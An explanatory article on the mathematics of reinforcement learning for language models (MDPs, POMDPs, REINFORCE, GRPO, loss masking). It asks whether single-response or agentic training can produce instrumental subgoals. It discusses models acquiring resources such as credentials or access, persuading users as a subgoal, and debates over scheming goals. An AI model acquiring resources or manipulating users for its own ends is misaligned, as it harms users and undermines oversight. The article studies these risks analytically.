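# Multi-turn and agentic reinforcement learning for language models: the formal models and the room they leave for subgoals

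## What does reinforcement learning train a language model to do, and what would count as a subgoal?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a person or program gives the outcome a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make actions like the ones that scored well more likely. OpenAI brought the method to large language models at scale in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and AI developers have since made it a standard late stage of training. At first they scored one reply at a time. Increasingly, they let a model work on a task for many steps, with access to a search engine, a code interpreter or someone's files, and score the result.

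In a task with many steps, some steps can be worth doing only for what they lead to. Looking up a timetable or getting access to an account, for example, earns no reward by itself. Whether training can make a model pursue such intermediate aims, including ones its developers would not like, depends partly on what the mathematics of training can express. The vocabulary for that mathematics comes from a field older than language models.

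### From predicting text to making decisions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; a program draws one, appends it and runs the model again. In the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters (its billions of internal numbers) so that it gives high probability to the actual next token in a huge body of text. A shorter second stage does the same with examples of instructions and good responses. Both stages train the model to imitate a target text, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a score for the model's output. That score typically comes from a check on the final answer, a person's preference between whole responses, or a pass or fail from a suite of software tests (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning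 on LLMs*).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with the example of a thermostat. The *state* is the room's temperature, say 65°F. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action based on the state, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise". A policy can also be random and give each action a probability. An *episode* is one run from start to finish.

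A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is this arrangement in general form. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix those probabilities, whatever happened earlier. The aim of training is a policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

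G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ sets how much a late reward counts. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the agent (whatever follows the policy) is "myopic" and has no reason to prepare for later steps. Developers usually set γ = 1 for language models because the episodes end. A reward at the last step then counts in full at the first.

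A language model can be fitted to this scheme in two ways. Yang and colleagues treat each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, each transition deterministically appends the new token, and the reward is usually zero until the response is complete. Lambert describes a coarser version in which the whole response is one action. The episode then ends, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote. This makes it a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and collects a reward, without influencing the next situation. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, start from the token-level version and note that it reduces to the bandit when transitions are deterministic and the whole sequence receives a single reward. Both versions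 correctly describe the same training run, but they make subgoals look different because only the token-level version has steps between the prompt and the finished response.

### Values, advantages and the update

Suppose an assistant has to get a traveller onto the last train home. The reward is 1 if the traveller ends up with a valid ticket for a train that runs, and 0 otherwise. The assistant can book at once, going by what it absorbed about the timetable in training, or search for today's departures first. Say that booking at once succeeds half the time and that searching first leads to success nine times in ten. Those two numbers are *Q-values*: Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The *value* V(s) is the expected return from the state itself, so it averages the Q-values by how often the policy takes each action. If the current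 policy searches a quarter of the time,

V = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The *advantage*, A = Q − V, is then +0.3 for searching and −0.1 for booking immediately. Searching has the higher advantage even though the search itself earns no reward.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest rule for turning scores into a better policy. Run the policy and record what happened. For each action, take the return that followed and subtract a baseline, meaning a rough expectation of what the return would have been anyway. If the difference is positive, shift the parameters so that the action becomes more probable in that state. If it is negative, shift them the other way. The size of the shift is proportional to the difference. In symbols:

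∇J = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return, E is an average over episodes, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action at step t, Gₜ is the return from that step on, and b is the baseline. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged, provided b does not depend on the action, and a good choice of b greatly reduces the noise. With b = V, the term in brackets estimates the advantage.

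In the train example, the rule raises the probability of searching because episodes that include a search end well more often. The formula uses only what followed the search and has no term for why searching helped.

Estimating V usually takes a second network, the *critic*, about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, does without one. It draws several responses to the same prompt, scores them all and uses the group as its own baseline:

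Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model samples four responses to a prompt that asks for a pancake recipe scaled from four people to six, and only the first gets the quantities right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The first response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a pointless remark about maple syrup in the correct response gets as much credit as the arithmetic. If three responses had been right, each would get +0.58 and the single failure would get −1.73, so the rarer outcome moves the policy more. If all four rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the responses don't push the policy in any direction. The original experiments sampled 64 responses per question, and a model with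 7 billion parameters went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

A *KL penalty* penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Lambert reports that many developers now switch it off when they train models to reason. A *verifier* is a program that scores a response, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a reliable verifier, hard questions and enough computing power as the three key ingredients for training a model to reason.

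### One response or many turns

The pancake recipe is an example of *single-response training*. Each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. Nobody follows the recipe, and the next prompt comes from the same list whatever the model writes. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes this kind of training as a "degenerate" decision process of length one.

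The train booking is a case of *agentic training*. A *turn* is one stretch of the model's output, up to the point where something replies. In the first turn, the model might ask when the traveller can get to the station. In the next, it searches and finds that the 23:10 is not running. Then it tries the 22:40 and sends a payment, which the bank declines. Meanwhile, things change outside the conversation. Seats sell out, a charge goes through or fails, and the traveller comes to believe that everything is arranged. Such facts make up the *external state*. The model sees only the replies, so Zhang and colleagues use a decision process with hidden state, a POMDP. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and uses the feedback to adapt its policy.

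Zhang and colleagues divide the model's possible actions into plain text, which leaves the external state alone, and structured actions, which query a tool or change something. But a message to a person can also change external state, because it can change what the person believes and does next. Clay and colleagues note that for a model in live conversation the transition rule depends on the human, which is why they restrict their analysis to responses that a verifier can score. An ordinary chat with no tools may therefore have external state. A setting has external state if anything outside the text can change in response to the model, and the number of messages is a poor guide to whether it does.

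### Instrumental subgoals

An *instrumental subgoal* is a condition worth bringing about because it raises expected later reward, not because it earns reward itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model that steers through a grid towards a goal square. In one version of the grid, a locked door blocks the way, so the model has to fetch a key first. The key earns no reward itself, but the value V of standing on a given square is higher with the key than without it, so having the key is an instrumental subgoal. In a second version, the door is gone but the key remains, so fetching it no longer helps the model reach the goal and can take the model out of its way.

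The same reasoning applies when the outcome depends on chance. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested this with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. For example, one starting state might lead to the good end state with a probability of 70%, and the other with 20%. If the good end state is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states are worth 0.7 and 0.2, solely because of where they lead. Language models' stated preferences over such states came closer to this pattern as the models became more capable. This is evidence about how models rank situations described to them, which is much weaker than evidence that they act to reach those situations.

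Two kinds of subgoal matter most in what follows. The first is information gathering, such as searching for departures, which helps the agent choose a train without changing which trains are available. The second is resource acquisition, which expands what the agent can do. For the booking assistant, a resource could be permission to charge the traveller's card or a stored password that saves time later. Most resources an assistant could use are this ordinary, but the definition sets no limit on how powerful a resource can be.

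Whether an act counts as a subgoal also depends on the reward function. Zhang and colleagues let agentic rewards cover progress at individual steps as well as the finished task. If a developer gives a small reward for every search, searching becomes a goal in its own right, and compulsive searching by the model is then not evidence of instrumental reasoning.

### Incentive and disposition

So far "worth bringing about" has meant worthwhile according to the training objective. An *incentive*, which is what the objective would reward, can differ from a *disposition*, which is what the trained model tends to do. In the grid without a door, there was no incentive to fetch the key, yet the experimenters found that useless objects like this still systematically influenced the model's behaviour.

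An incentive can also fail to produce the disposition. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce one particular film quotation, rewarding all of them only for the exact words. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, learned it after some 40 steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. REINFORCE-type updates can strengthen only outputs that the policy samples. The researchers found, however, that with partial credit for near misses, a model can learn behaviour it almost never showed at the start.

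*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) distinguishes two meanings of "incentive". One is the policy that training would converge to in the limit, which is what theorems about optimal policies apply to. The other is the direction in which each update pushes the policy along the way, which the REINFORCE formula describes.

Researchers disagree about what dispositions reward tends to create. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* treats reward as a mechanism that shapes a network's habits of thought, and denies that the trained agent will come to value reward for its own sake. *Scheming AIs* (2023) agrees that a goal-directed model need not have reward as its goal, but finds it natural to expect goals close to reward. Good behaviour in training cannot easily settle the matter because, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*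 points out, a model that pursues reward, a model with a collection of context-dependent habits and a model with some nearly arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that training reinforces. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. We therefore cannot predict that a trained model will acquire resources just from a proof that its objective rewards doing so, or infer from a model's collecting passwords that its objective rewarded collecting them.

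The claim to test is that a formal model of training allows incentives for instrumental subgoals only if it includes external state. If an episode is a single response, the argument goes, nothing the model does can change a later situation, so no action can be worth taking for its effect on one. If the model can act on files, permissions or a user, an early action can be worth taking because it makes a later one possible, as picking up a key makes it possible to open a door. The obvious objection is that a single response also has intermediate steps if each token is treated as an action, and a line of working that earns no reward by itself can make the right answer more likely.

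## How is a multi-turn task written as a decision process with hidden state?

To weigh that objection, we need a model that separates what an agent has written, what it has read and what is true outside the text. The usual choice is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains the model to AI researchers, drawing on operations research. Its example is a robot in a large office building, where many corridors look alike and the robot sometimes overshoots its turns.

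### A service to repair

Suppose an online service is down and an agent has to restore it. The cause is equally likely to be fault A or fault B, and the prompt doesn't indicate which. The agent can read a log that shows the fault, or request write access to the service's settings, which is always granted. Each of these actions gives a reward of −0.1. The agent can also apply the fix for A or the fix for B, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 if the fix works. In a fraction q of tasks, a fix works only with write access, and neither the prompt nor the log shows which tasks those are.

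*AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, treats similar facts as hidden: what the user really wants, how each tool is implemented and whether each service is healthy.

In full, a POMDP is a list of nine items, ⟨S, 𝒜, p, R, Ω, O, μ, T, γ⟩. For the repair task, they are as follows.

- S is the set of states. A state records the fault, whether a fix needs write access and whether the agent has write access. That makes eight states, plus two end states, "repaired" and "not repaired".
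- 𝒜 is the set of actions: read the log, request access, apply fix A, apply fix B.
- p(s′ | s, a) is the transition rule. Reading the log leaves the state as it was. A request changes "no access" to "access". A fix leads to "repaired" if it matches the fault and the agent has any access it needs, and otherwise to "not repaired".
- R(s, a) is the reward: −0.1 for reading the log or requesting access, 1 for a fix that works and 0 for a fix that fails.
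- Ω is the set of observations: the prompt, "fault A", "fault B", "access granted", "fix worked" and "fix failed".
- O(o | s′, a) is the observation function, the probability of seeing o after action a has led to state s′. Here there is no noise. Reading the log, for instance, always produces the name of the true fault.
- μ is the starting distribution. Each fault has probability ½, a fix needs access with probability q whichever the fault, and the agent starts without access.
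- T is the horizon, the largest number of turns in an episode. Three are enough here.
- γ is the discount factor, here 1.

Without Ω and O, this would be an ordinary MDP. One possible *trajectory*, meaning the full record of an episode, runs like this:

| Turn | Hidden state before the action | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fault B, access needed, no access | read the log | "fault B" | −0.1 |
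| 1 | fault B, access needed, no access | request access | "access granted" | −0.1 |
| 2 | fault B, access needed, has access | apply fix B | "fix worked" | 1 |

The return is 0.8. Reading the log changed only what the agent could know, while the request changed the service's permissions. These actions match the two kinds of subgoal from the previous section, information gathering and resource acquisition, but a POMDP does not sort actions this way. For every action, the transition rule describes what it changes and the observation function describes what it reveals. Kaelbling and colleagues count this as a strength because, in general, every action has both kinds of effect. A robot that stops to ask the way also loses time, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

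### Beliefs and histories

A *belief state* assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

bel′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) bel(s) / Pr(o | a, bel)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before o is taken into account. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the agent would be likely to see o, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the trajectory above, reading the log raises the probability of fault B from ½ to 1. The probability that a fix needs access stays at q throughout.

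Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with more noise. A robot is in one of four squares in a row, and every square looks the same except the third, which is the goal. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the robot west, unless a wall stops it. If the robot moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second such move they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Most of the probability is now on the last square, even though it looks the same as the first two.

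A correctly computed belief contains everything in the past that bears on the present state. The agent can therefore treat the belief itself as the state of a new, fully visible MDP, in which the reward for an action is its average over the states the agent thinks possible. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this doesn't reward the agent for mere optimism, because the belief comes from a correct model of the world and its probabilities are therefore the true ones. A language model's beliefs aren't guaranteed to meet that condition.

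Nor does a language model carry out the calculation explicitly. Its context contains the *history*,

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ),

that is, everything it has seen and written so far in the episode. Anyone who knows μ, p and O can work out the belief from the history, so the best policy that reads histories does at least as well as the best policy that reads beliefs. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) likens a model's internal updating to approximate belief tracking, and notes that exact planning over beliefs is computationally intractable. The likeness is an interpretation and leaves open how accurate the model's implicit beliefs are.

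The history can itself serve as a state. Given hₜ and the next action, the probability of each possible reply is fixed, so histories have the Markov property. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Frans, Rush and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to train coding agents, treating past observations and actions as the complete state. This is sound for choosing actions as long as the policy sees the whole history.

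But the history is not the state of the world. The agent would have seen the same replies in the trajectory above even if the service had never needed write access. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes the step from one history to the next as deterministic, but this is true only once the reply is known. The first look at the log returns "fault A" half the time and "fault B" the other half. Treating the history as the state also hides the difference between the two subgoals. Reading the log and requesting access each add a line of text, but requesting access also changes the service's permissions, which only the underlying state shows.

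### The one-step process and the agentic one

Zhang and colleagues compare the two kinds of training. They call the first "preference-based" fine-tuning, although they include rewards from verifiers in it.

| | Single-response training | Agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| State | one prompt | full world state sₜ, seen through oₜ = O(sₜ) |
| Horizon | T = 1 | T > 1 |
| Action | text | text or a structured action |
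| Next state | the end, with certainty | drawn from P(sₜ₊₁ \| sₜ, aₜ) |
| Reward | one score, r(a) | for the task, and possibly for single steps |
| Objective | E[r(a)] | E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] |

With T = 1 the process reduces to a bandit. Comparing the single-turn and multi-turn cases changes several things at once, including the number of turns and whether facts are hidden, but these can vary separately. A chess player makes many moves while seeing the whole board. A repair task cut down to one turn still has a hidden fault, but the agent can only guess at it. Gathering information about hidden facts is worthwhile only if there is a later turn in which to use it.

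The observation formula in the agentic column, oₜ = O(sₜ), does not fit the repair task because it depends on the state alone. Reading the log does not change the state of the service, so under this formula the agent would see the same thing before and after reading it. This can be fixed by letting O depend on the action as well, as Kaelbling and colleagues do, or by storing the latest reply in the state.

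Zhang and colleagues also let the agent choose its action from the current observation alone. Kaelbling and colleagues call this approach naive, because a robot would do the same thing in every corridor that looked alike. In the repair task, an agent that read the log and then requested access would see only "access granted" when it had to pick a fix, so it would have to guess. It could avoid this by requesting access before reading the log. An agent that sees the whole history can take the two steps in either order. Papers on training agents commonly condition the policy on the history, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

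### The user as hidden state or as a second agent

The third problem with this formulation matters more for subgoals. Zhang and colleagues' rule that text does not change the external state fails once a person reads the text, as the previous section noted.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) models customer service for a shop and an airline. The hidden state consists of a database and the state of a user, played by a second language model. The user's state consists of private instructions and the conversation so far. When the agent sends a message, the program adds it to the conversation and samples the user's reply, so every message changes the hidden state by definition. Tool calls change the database deterministically, but the user's replies are random.

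*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) takes this further with a telephone-support task in which the user has tools too. If the customer's phone is in airplane mode, the agent cannot turn airplane mode off and can only write a message asking the customer to do so. If the customer complies, the phone reconnects, and a program checks the phone's status and gives the reward. The agent only wrote text, but that text led to the change in the phone's state that the reward depends on. Success rates fell by around 20 percentage points when models had to guide a user instead of operating all the tools themselves, so getting someone else to act was a substantial part of the difficulty.

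In *CoVe* (2026), the user's intent is part of the hidden state and can change in response to the agent's actions. *EAU* (2026) states that an agent may have to negotiate with the user and even persuade them. Changing what the user believes or wants can therefore be an instrumental subgoal, even when the agent has no tools.

Barres and colleagues model the user as a second player in a decentralized POMDP, where each player has their own actions and observations and both share one reward. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes the same benchmark as an ordinary POMDP, with the user's goal in the hidden state and the user's responses in the transition rule. For training the agent, the two descriptions are equivalent if the user's way of responding stays fixed, because the user is then another source of randomness. If developers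 trained the simulated user at the same time, the transition rule would change during training, and a single fixed POMDP would no longer describe the agent's problem.

### Tokens, turns and what carries over

In the repair task, each action is a whole turn, including any reasoning the model writes before it calls a tool. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) uses the same division of labour, with tokens as actions for single-response reasoning and turns as actions for agents. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

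log π(aₜ | hₜ) = Σⱼ log π(yₜ,ⱼ | hₜ, yₜ,₁, …, yₜ,ⱼ₋₁),

where yₜ,ⱼ is the j-th token of turn t. If every token in a turn gets the same advantage, REINFORCE makes the same update at either level.

The choice between tokens and turns as actions matters when a critic estimates a separate value at every token. Within a turn, the text grows one token at a time, and then a whole block of tool output arrives at once. *Turn-PPO* (2025) argues that this jump makes the critic noisier and its advantage estimates less accurate, so it treats turns as the actions. ArCHer learns values for whole turns and uses them to train the policy that chooses each token.

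The choice also determines what counts as an intermediate step. A token-level version of the repair task could have hundreds of steps, but the service would change only when a turn ended and a tool ran. The remaining steps would only add tokens to the agent's own text, and the objection from the previous section relied on steps of this kind.

The history of a long task can exceed the model's context. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) assumes that the agent sees only a bounded window of its history. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows the input to each model call to be a summary of earlier steps. If the summary leaves out the name of the fault, the agent has to guess or read the log again, even though the full history contains the answer. The visible context is then no longer a Markov state. An agent can guard against this loss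 by saving notes in a file, which is part of the external state. Writing the notes is worthwhile only because a later turn can read them.

Modellers must also choose what carries over between episodes. Yao and colleagues run each task several times from the same starting point, so only the sampled wording of the agent and the user varies. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) likewise starts each task from a default customer database, with task-specific changes where needed. Training with GRPO relies on a similar reset, because it compares several attempts at one task. In the repair task, too, every episode begins without write access, so access can raise the reward only within the episode in which the agent obtains it. If permissions carried over, the start of one episode would depend on what the agent did in the last one. The correct model would then be one long process, in which a single request for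 access could raise the reward many times.

### Why the environment drops out of the gradient

The probability of a whole trajectory τ is a product of everything that has to happen for it to occur:

P(τ) = μ(s₀) O(o₀ | s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) O(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

The product runs over the turns, and O(o₀ | s₀) is the probability of the prompt. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the π terms depend on the model's parameters, so all the others vanish when we differentiate with respect to those parameters:

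∇ log P(τ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The expected return is J = Σ P(τ) G(τ), summed over all trajectories, where G(τ) is the return. Since ∇P = P ∇ log P, its gradient is

∇J = E[ G(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ].

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, derives this for a state the agent can see. A hidden state adds only the O terms, which do not depend on the model's parameters either. We can therefore estimate the gradient from sampled episodes without knowing the transition probabilities, as the lecture notes for Stanford's machine learning course CS229 point out. Subtracting a baseline and counting only the reward that follows each action gives the REINFORCE formula from the previous section.

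The environment still determines which trajectories occur and what returns they receive. In the repair trajectory, the gradient has three terms, one for each action, and each is multiplied by the return of 0.8 before any baseline is subtracted. The request for access would get the same credit in a task where access made no difference, so we can tell whether requests help only by averaging over many tasks.

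In practice, developers often join all the turns of an episode into one long sequence of tokens. The model wrote some of those tokens, and tools or users supplied the rest. To match the gradient above, the *loss* (the quantity that training reduces) has to leave out the tokens the model did not write:

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ Aᵢ log π(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage for token i. The mask mᵢ is 1 if the model wrote the token, and 0 if it came from the prompt, a tool or the user. The model still reads the masked tokens, and they affect what it writes next. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that without the mask, developers would train the model to predict a search engine's output as if it were the model's own choice. In the repair task, a successful episode would then make the model more likely to produce the words "access granted" itself.

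Experiments mostly support masking. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using search. Its average score over seven test sets was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without. Masking improved the scores on five sets and did not change them on the other two. *Search-R1* (2025) also found that masking helped a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Tool-Star* (2025), which trained a model to use several tools, removing the mask made the reward collapse to −1. The researchers contrast this with earlier single-tool results and suggest that feedback from several tools may make training less stable.

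In *SSRL* (2025), the model wrote its own "search results" from memory, so those tokens were the policy's output and the derivation gives no reason to mask them. Masking them still improved performance, so the benefit must have another cause, at least in that case.

Learning to predict a tool's output isn't harmful in itself, either. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a second loss, with no mask, that trained the model to predict the next observation regardless of how the episode turned out. A third loss trained it to infer which action had led from one observation to the next. With both additions, a small model's success rate rose from 72.8% to 77.4% on simulated household tasks and from 56.8% to 67.0% on simulated online shopping. The reason for the mask is therefore specifically to avoid multiplying the probability of text the agent didn't write by the agent's advantage.

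Luo and colleagues avoid the mask by splitting an episode into training examples, one for each model call, and training only on the output of each call. This also makes it easy to give the model a summary instead of the full history.

### When "POMDP" is only a label

Many papers call the task a POMDP but omit the part of the definition that makes the state hidden. Wang and colleagues list states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount but no observation function, and they use "state" for what the agent sees. Their policy takes the whole history as input, so this does not affect training. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as a function of the state, which the agent in a POMDP cannot observe directly.

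The notation in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) has a more serious consequence, because it makes the next observation a function of the previous observation and the action. The repair task has no such function, since applying fix B after "access granted" works if the fault is B and fails if it is A. Taken literally, the formula rules out hidden facts that affect later replies, which removes most reasons for looking anything up.

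*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) also applies the POMDP label to training with no external state. It describes ordinary training on human preferences as a POMDP in which each action is a token and the observation is the text so far, but it names no hidden fact that a token could change or reveal. A few lines later, it calls the problem a contextual bandit.

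## Can training on single responses produce subgoals?

An earlier objection was that a line of working within a single response can itself be an instrumental subgoal. Whether such a step resembles fetching a key or requesting access depends on what changes while the model writes.

### From tokens to a bandit

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) examines the token-level decision process that underlies most training of reasoning models. Each action appends a token, and a verifier scores the finished text. Researchers usually leave this process implicit, as *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) notes, although its design has large consequences.

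Samineni and colleagues point out two assumptions. The first is that a state consists only of the prompt and the agent's own past actions. A robot that moves east arrives somewhere it did not make and may not recognise, whereas a language model that writes a token arrives at the old text plus that token. The second is that the reward comes only at the end and the training algorithm spreads it evenly over all the tokens.

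If states are just text, choosing tokens one at a time is equivalent to choosing a whole response, because any probability distribution over complete responses can be written as a chain of next-token probabilities, and vice versa. No reply arrives between tokens, so the model gets no new information that could justify a change of plan. Samineni and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a contextual bandit, in which each possible response is a single option, or "arm", assembled token by token.

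### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

The assumption of even credit leads to a further claim, about the training algorithm. For a group of n responses, GRPO maximizes

J = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σⱼ min( ρᵢⱼAᵢ, clip(ρᵢⱼ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ ) ] − β·KL

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢⱼ compares the probability of token j under the current policy with its probability under the policy that sampled it. These policies can differ because developers often make several updates from one batch of responses. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further once it has left a narrow band around 1. The last term is the KL penalty.

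Samineni and colleagues drop the KL penalty, citing evidence that it has little effect, and assume that every ratio stays within the band, so that clipping never comes into play. Since Aᵢ is the same for every token in a response, it can move outside the inner sum:

J = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ (Aᵢ/|yᵢ|) Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ ]

When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group is correct, each correct response has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one has an advantage of −√(p/(1−p)). For p = ¼, these are +1.73 and −0.58, as in the pancake example. The update makes the tokens of correct responses more probable and those of wrong responses less probable.

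The first half of that update is an older method that samples responses, fine-tunes the model on those the verifier accepts, and repeats. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, and argue that GRPO is the same method with wrong responses included with a negative sign. They tested this on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and on Countdown, where the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives test accuracy in percent for two sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model.

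| Training | 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.5B, Countdown | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Fine-tuning, correct responses only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Fine-tuning, wrong responses only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

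Fine-tuning on both kinds of response comes close to GRPO in three of the four columns and trails by 5.5 points in the other. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the scores on GSM8K were 91.5% and 92.1%. The two methods differed more when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on GSM8K and tested on harder competition problems, where it scored 34.0% with GRPO and 49.4% with fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning version is also closer to GRPO than its name suggests. Its implementation restores the ratio and clipping, and skips groups in which all responses are correct or all are wrong. The main remaining differences are that it has no KL penalty and gives correct and wrong responses a fixed weight of one half each, whereas GRPO adjusts the weights according to p. The experiments therefore mostly show that the KL penalty and the adjusted weights matter little on such tasks.

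We can conclude less about subgoals from the fine-tuning result than from the bandit result, because the fine-tuning result does not depend on states being text. The masked loss for agents in the previous section also multiplies log-probabilities by advantages, so GRPO on the repair task would in effect fine-tune the model on its successful episodes and against its failures. If successful episodes contained more requests for access than failed ones, such requests would become more common. Filtered fine-tuning can therefore reinforce an instrumental subgoal.

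Samineni and colleagues use the same analysis to explain why responses often grow longer during training. GRPO in its original form divides each response's advantage by its length, so a wrong response receives a smaller penalty per token when it is longer. With an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 for a 100-token response and about 0.0015 for a 400-token one. For correct responses, the same division favours shorter ones. When the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, the wrong responses eventually became much longer while the correct ones stayed about the same length. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 had instead taken growth in response length as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work.

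This bias comes from dividing by each response's own length, and giving equal credit to every token in a response would not cause it alone. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids a length bias by dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch instead, while still spreading credit evenly within each response. So longer responses are poor evidence that a model has learned to benefit from extra working, at least when training divided by each response's own length.

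### Partial responses still differ in value

Parts of a response can differ in usefulness even when the whole response is described as one action. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no discounting, the value V of a partial response is the probability that the current policy will complete it correctly. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates this value by stopping at an intermediate step, sampling several continuations and averaging their rewards. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it (*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, 2025). *TPPO* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling to trace how values change during a correct response and an incorrect one.

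On several sets of mathematics problems, *VinePPO* consistently outperformed methods that give every step the same credit. It also outperformed PPO, an older algorithm whose critic is meant to estimate the value of each step but was barely better than chance at ranking candidate next steps. So some steps in a solution matter more than others, and training can benefit from identifying them.

These estimates are possible because the text is nearly the whole state, so a program can feed a partial response back to the model any number of times. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cautions that re-reading the text of an agent's episode does not restore the environment in which it took place.

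Samineni and colleagues say that spreading credit evenly across a response relaxes the usual premise that an agent makes intermediate decisions based on expected future returns. This is right for a single sample, where an idle remark about maple syrup gets as much credit as the arithmetic. But over many samples, a useful line gets more credit on average than an idle remark, because the useful line appears more often in correct responses than in incorrect ones and the idle remark does not.

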